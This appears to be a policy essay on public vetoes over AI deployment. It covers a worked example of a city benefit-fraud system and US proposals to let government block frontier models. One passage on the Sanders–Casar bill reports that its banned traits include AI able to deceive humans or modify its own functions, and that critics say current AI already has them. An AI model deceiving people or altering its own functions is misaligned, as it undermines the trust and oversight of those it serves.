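Suppose a city of 200,000 wants an AI system to flag benefit fraud among 12,000 claimants, of whom 240 are committing fraud. The system would flag 600 claims a year, 150 of them fraudulent. It would save £900,000 a year and cost £300,000 to run, a net saving of £600,000. Officials would stop each flagged claimant's payments for six weeks while they investigated. The 450 innocent people flagged each year would lose about £1,000 each in rent arrears and bank charges, or £450,000 in total.

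### Who holds the veto

The broadest option is to give a vote to everyone the system affects, which philosophers call the all-affected principle. Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) defends the principle but shows that it is hard to limit, because who is affected depends on what the city decides. If the city checks only housing claims, the system does not affect people who claim disability benefit, but the city could have chosen to check their claims too. Leaving them out would mean using the result of a decision to choose who takes part in it. Goodin concludes that everyone any possible decision might affect should have a vote, which in principle could be nearly everyone in the world.

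Critics reply that being affected does not by itself give someone a right to decide. In an example from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), four men propose to the same woman. Her answer will change all their lives, but nobody thinks they should vote on it. Other critics would give the right to decide only to people whom a decision coerces. Claimants would qualify, because the city would investigate them whether they agreed or not.

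*Democracy and Proportionality* (Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, 2010) proposes giving people power in proportion to their stake. The average claimant would lose £37.50 a year, while the saving is worth £3 a year to each resident, so a claimant has about twelve times as much at stake. Giving the veto to the claimants alone is simpler than giving each of them twelve votes and has a similar effect.

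A small body acting for the claimants could negotiate with the city, which 12,000 people cannot easily do. But it may not represent them, as when service providers stood in for families in Allegheny County. Claimants have reason to worry if the city suggests the members or funds the organisations they work for. Drawing members by lot from the claimants avoids this. Sahoo and colleagues also want people who use a veto to be protected from retaliation. The city pays the claimants' benefits, so an outside body should run any vote and keep the ballots secret.

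### Threshold and quorum

The simplest rule lets a majority of those voting refuse the system. A handful of people could then block it, so drafters often add a quorum. Suppose the vote counts only if 40 percent of claimants (4,800) take part. If 4,000 vote against the system and 1,000 for it, the refusal stands. But if the 1,000 supporters stay at home, turnout falls to 4,000 and the vote is void. The supporters therefore do better by not voting, and may avoid campaigning for the same reason. Italian politicians who want to keep a law often urge people to boycott the referendum on repealing it, because the result counts only if more than half the electorate votes.

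It is better to require a minimum number of votes against. If a refusal needs a majority and at least 3,000 votes (a quarter of all claimants), the 4,000 opponents win whatever the supporters do. Requiring two thirds of the votes for a refusal would prevent a narrow refusal, but it would also let the city impose the system when 60 percent of voters had rejected it.

### Disclosure and independent advice

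Three quarters of the people this system flags are innocent. The supplier could still truthfully call it 95.5 percent accurate, because it misclassifies only 540 of the 12,000 claimants (the 450 innocent people it flags and the 90 fraudsters it misses). A system that never flagged anyone would be more accurate, at 98 percent.

The city should therefore have to disclose how many innocent people the system flags and which groups they belong to. Claimants also need to know what data the system uses, what happens to people it flags, and how else the city could tackle fraud. The city can fairly withhold details that would help fraudsters, as long as an independent adviser sees them.

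The city should pay for the adviser, since it gains from the deployment, but the claimants' representatives should choose the adviser. They should also control the adviser's contract, or the city could end it when the adviser asks awkward questions. If the adviser is still waiting for test data halfway through the process, the deadline should be extended.

### When the decision falls

Claimants should decide before the city signs a contract. After that, a refusal could mean paying the supplier for nothing, or facing a lawsuit like the one Trenton faces from its data centre developer. A city can also commit itself through its budget. If next year's budget already counts on the £600,000, refusing the system means cutting something else, such as a library, and claimants may be blamed for the cut.

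Deciding early also has a drawback, because people may know very little about the system. Traditional owners in Australia's Northern Territory have this problem when they have to refuse a mine before exploration starts. The city can reduce the problem by running the system on old cases before the vote, without acting on the results. The agreement for the test should state that the supplier has no right to a full contract.

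### Approval with conditions

A yes-or-no vote can miss the best option. Suppose claimants ask that an official check the evidence before stopping anyone's payments. Some fraudsters would collect money for longer, costing the city £100,000 a year, but the loss to innocent claimants would fall from £450,000 to £50,000.

| Decision | City's net saving | Innocent claimants' loss | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
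| Refuse | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Approve as proposed | £600,000 | £450,000 | £150,000 |
| Approve with the check | £500,000 | £50,000 | £450,000 |

Claimants could also use the power to set conditions to demand unrelated concessions, as some German employers say works councils do. The law could limit conditions to the system's own effects. Unenforceable conditions are a more common problem. Claimants can prove a breach of "no payment stops until a named official has signed the file" much more easily than a breach of "officials will review cases where feasible". The contract should let the city switch the system off without penalty if anyone proves a breach.

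### What reopens consent

If every change to the model required fresh consent, claimants might have to vote on each monthly update, and most would soon stop voting. If only "major" changes required consent, the supplier could avoid a vote by describing retraining as maintenance. The claimants' adviser should be suspicious if the release notes describe a "routine update" but include no test results.

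Changes are easier to define by their effects on people. The rules could require the city to seek consent again if it adds a new data source, checks a new group, or attaches a harsher consequence to a flag. Mushkani recommends that cities include update clauses and end dates in their contracts for AI in public spaces.

A rise in errors should also reopen consent, and a sensible rule would measure that rise over a year, with a much higher monthly limit for emergencies. Claimants accepted about 450 wrongful flags a year, or 37.5 a month. If the errors are independent, chance alone would almost never raise the annual total by 20 percent, to 540. But it would produce a monthly total at least 20 percent above average, or 45 flags, in about one month out of eight, so a monthly trigger at that level would cause repeated false alarms.

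### Who may override a refusal

Without an override, 3,000 claimants could stop the system even if fraud were bankrupting the city. Someone other than the city has to hold the power to override them. A minister could decide quickly but may want the same savings as the city, so a tribunal is probably the safer choice.

Before overriding a refusal, the tribunal should have to find that the refusal would seriously harm other people and that no condition or alternative measure would prevent that harm. "The public interest" is too loose a test, because almost any saving would qualify. If the first successful override rests mainly on the £600,000, the veto is unlikely to survive many more applications to override it.

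Deadlines matter as much as grounds. The city could have four weeks to apply to overturn a refusal, and the tribunal four more to rule. The system would be off in the meantime. If either missed its deadline, the refusal would stand.

### Silence and expiry

Claimants may fail to answer because they do not mind, or because the city sent them 900 pages in the last week before the deadline. If silence counted as refusal, a useful system could be stopped because claimants were indifferent, but treating silence as consent gives the city a reason to keep them uninformed. A reasonable compromise is to count silence as consent only if an independent official has certified that claimants had the documents, the money for advice and the full time to decide.

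People who have studied the options may still have no preference. When Montréal residents compared images from two versions of an AI model, 1,100 of their 2,100 judgements were neutral. Mushkani argues that cities should treat such answers as useful information rather than forcing a preference. A ballot paper could include a "no view" option, and the organisers could publish how many people chose it.

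Consent could lapse after three years, because the claimants and the city's use of the system will have changed. A refusal should lapse too, or today's claimants would bind people who claim decades from now. Mining companies in the Northern Territory must wait five years after a refusal to reapply, which seems long for software, so two years may be enough. The ban on reapplying should cover any system with the same purpose and consequences, since a supplier can easily change a product's name.

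### Three ways to vote on the same system

Suppose the city has 150,000 eligible voters, including all 12,000 claimants. Seventy percent of claimants oppose the system, and 60 percent of everyone else supports it. Suppose also, for the table, that people who vote are typical of their group and that claimants need at least 3,000 votes to refuse.

| Turnout | Citywide vote | Claimants' vote |
|---|---|---|
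| 60% of claimants, 60% of others | Approved, 51,840 to 38,160 | Refused, 5,040 to 2,160 |
| 60% of claimants, 10% of others | Refused, 10,560 to 10,440 | Refused, 5,040 to 2,160 |
| 30% of claimants, 30% of others | Approved, 25,920 to 19,080 | Not refused: 2,520 to 1,080 against, but short of 3,000 |

Claimants lose the citywide vote unless very few other residents take part, so the vote does not reliably protect them. In the second row, they win by 120 votes because nine in ten other residents did not vote.

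In the claimants' vote, opponents need a turnout of about 36 percent to reach the 3,000-vote minimum. At 30 percent turnout, they win by more than two to one but still fail to stop the system. The minimum prevents a tiny group from blocking the system, but it also lets the city benefit from low turnout, which is another reason for an outside body to run the vote.

The third option is a council vote, with advice from a panel of 24 claimants drawn by lot. Suppose 22 of the 40 councillors favour the system. If the panel can only advise, the system goes ahead unless at least two of those councillors change their minds. A stronger rule would require a two-thirds majority of the council (27 votes) whenever most of the panel objects, so the 22 supporters would be too few to approve the system.

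A random panel would probably reflect the claimants' opposition. If members kept their initial views, a majority would oppose the system 97 percent of the time, but two thirds would oppose it only 73 percent of the time. A simple majority is therefore a better trigger for the stronger rule.

Turnout affects the council's decision because claimants who rarely vote cannot threaten to unseat a councillor. For example, a councillor might win by 90 votes in a ward with 600 claimants, 120 of whom voted. If another 240 vote next time, and 70 percent of them back an opponent who would scrap the system and the rest back the councillor, the opponent gains 96 votes on the councillor and wins.

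The claimants' vote is the best of the three for this city, because refusing the deployment would cost other residents only about £3 a year each. Fraudsters could vote too, but there are only 240 of them, too few to have changed the result when opponents won by 2,880 votes at 60 percent turnout. The council vote with the two-thirds rule is a reasonable second choice, especially for a city that cannot afford a separate ballot.

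### Timetable and budget

The claimants' vote works better with the panel, which can negotiate terms for all the claimants to accept or refuse.

| Week | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | The city publishes its proposal and appoints an outside body to run the vote |
| 2–5 | The outside body draws the panel by lot, and the panel chooses its adviser |
| 6–12 | The adviser tests the system on old cases |
| 13–16 | The panel and the city negotiate conditions |
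| 17–18 | Every claimant receives the final terms and the adviser's findings |
| 19–21 | Claimants vote by post, by phone or online |
| 22 | The outside body announces the result; if claimants accept, the city can sign |
| 23–26 | If they refuse, the city can apply for an override |
| 27–30 | The tribunal rules |

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Panel: 24 people for 6 days at £150 a day | £21,600 |
| Advisers: 60 days at £800 a day | £48,000 |
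| Venues, interpreters and childcare | £15,400 |
| Two mailings to 12,000 claimants at £1.50 each | £36,000 |
| Running the vote | £24,000 |
| Total | £145,000 |

The total is about £12 per claimant, or three months of the expected saving. A council vote would need only the first three items, which cost £85,000. A separate citywide ballot, at £2 per eligible voter, would add £300,000 to that, though holding it on an election day would cost less.

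Delay could cost the city more than holding the vote. The city would forgo about £11,500 in net savings each week without the system, or roughly £254,000 over 22 weeks. The real figure should be lower, because the city can compare suppliers and draft the contract during those weeks as long as it does not sign.

### When everyone is affected

This design depends on a list of 12,000 people. Nobody could draw up such a list for the release of a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time. People in almost any country might use it, and someone could use it to attack a hospital's computers or design a biological weapon. The victims might never have heard of the model. Goodin's conclusion that nearly everyone should have a vote seems absurd for a benefit system, but with a frontier model nearly everyone could be at risk.

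Limiting the vote to the most exposed people does not solve the problem, because a pandemic could reach anyone. A vote in the United States would leave out about 96 percent of the world's population. It would be just as hard to list the people who stand to gain, such as patients whose treatment the model might help discover. Landemore's global assembly could represent this public by sampling it, but no government has given the assembly the power to stop a release.

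Sahoo and colleagues would let a veto stop deployment but not publication. That distinction makes sense for a military contract, but not when a developer publishes a model's weights, because doing so also deploys the model.

### Letting the state block a frontier model

Since no bounded public can hold the veto, most proposals give it to a government. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but wants a law to slow it down. The law would bind Anthropic, the company Amodei runs. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, a government agency could block a training run as well as a release if a model reached a set level of capability without matching safeguards. Parekh calls this close to a licence to train.

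The proposal goes well beyond a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates thought this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic agreed to revise the draft. The advocates had good reason to worry, because the company may already have published the weights by the time a government can show that a risk is imminent.

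Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further than Amodei. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their bill would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before deploying it to the public.

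| | Anthropic's October draft | Amodei's November outline | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must do | Let registered evaluators examine it periodically | Assess a model's risks when training or internal use starts, and allow outside testing | Submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment |
| What justifies a block | An imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Capability without matching safeguards | Superintelligence, a listed dangerous trait, or failure to win approval |
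| What the government can stop | Release or use | Training or release | Development or deployment |

These proposals involve many of the choices the city faced, including what happens if the government doesn't act. Suppose companies finish 30 models a year and the agency has staff to review 10. Under the October draft, companies could release the other 20 unless someone showed that they were dangerous, while under the Sanders–Casar bill those models would have to wait. The bill would therefore give companies a strong reason to support a larger budget for the agency, whereas under the October draft they would benefit from a smaller one.

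The trigger is just as hard to draft. The traits that the Sanders–Casar bill would ban include the ability to deceive humans or modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the listed traits. If so, the agency would have to ban ordinary products or leave the law unenforced, and companies would soon expect it not to enforce the law. Amodei's thresholds avoid this by letting a capable model be deployed if its safeguards are good enough, but they give enormous discretion to whoever judges the safeguards. Parekh reports that Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions.

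Whoever pays the evaluators may influence them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a rule in the October draft that would let AI companies pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who hopes for next year's contract would still have a reason to be lenient. The city's solution, in which the companies pay into a fund and someone else chooses the evaluators, would work better.

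A federal veto could also override a stronger state veto. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a September draft from Senate negotiators would override state AI laws. Amodei would let states go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees, and also backs Amodei's view that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Lawsuits would give people some power, but only after they have been harmed.

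In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, objects to a permanent ban by one country, though he supports an AI agency and possibly a temporary pause. A ban that only the United States obeyed would leave Americans exposed to models from elsewhere. The Sanders-Casar bill calls for international agreements but would not wait for them. It also has little chance of becoming law soon. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) considered it unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, and although Democrats will control both houses from January, the president could veto it.

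Companies can slow down without a law, but then they set the terms. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to improve later ones. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, proposes a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. OpenAI's leaders published their own call for limits on the same day but, Parekh notes, gave the government no role in enforcing them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and questions whether the industry should police itself at all.

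None of these plans gives the affected public a vote. The Sanders–Casar agency would have an advisory board, but its members would be AI experts. Americans could influence how a blocking power is used by electing the people who control it, while people in other countries would have to hope that US officials considered their interests.

### What would count as public buy-in

A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, gives the public a more direct role. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people signed the statement. The ban would cover only AI that could outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, so it would not stop every frontier model.

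The two conditions have different purposes. A government agency could decide that a system was safe, but the public might still reject it because of what it would do to jobs or to human control over the future. The buy-in condition would then keep the ban in place, so as written it is a public veto. But the statement does not specify whose support counts, how to measure it, or how much is enough.

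Polls would be the cheapest measure of public opinion, but their results are easy to overstate. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports a US poll in which 5 percent supported the current unregulated development and 64 percent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. In the same announcement, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure seems to count everyone who did not choose the status quo as an opponent of the race, including people with no opinion. A company could misuse the same method just as easily by counting as supporters everyone who did not demand a permanent ban.

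The threshold for public support could decide whether the ban ever ends. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 percent of Americans think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. If they did not change their minds, support for lifting the ban could not exceed 70 percent.

| Support needed to lift the ban | Share of the other 70 percent who must agree |
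|---|---|
| 50% | 71% |
| 60% | 86% |
| Two thirds | 95% |
| 75% | Impossible |

A legislature could avoid relying on polls by voting twice to lift the ban, with an election in between. Sweden changes its constitution this way. Voters would have months to hear the arguments and could remove politicians who had misjudged them. But an election can be years away, so patients might wait that long for treatments that a safe system could have found. Supporters of the ban would probably accept the delay, since a mistaken release could be impossible to reverse.

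Even a careful American vote would not show whether people in other countries agreed. *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by someone who signed the statement, argues that without a global consensus everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the gains. That is a good reason to seek agreement abroad. But if every government must agree, any one of them could hold out for chips or money, much like the last of the ten households to sign. Requiring agreement only from most governments, representing most of the world's people, would remove that power, but it would also impose the risk on countries that had refused it.
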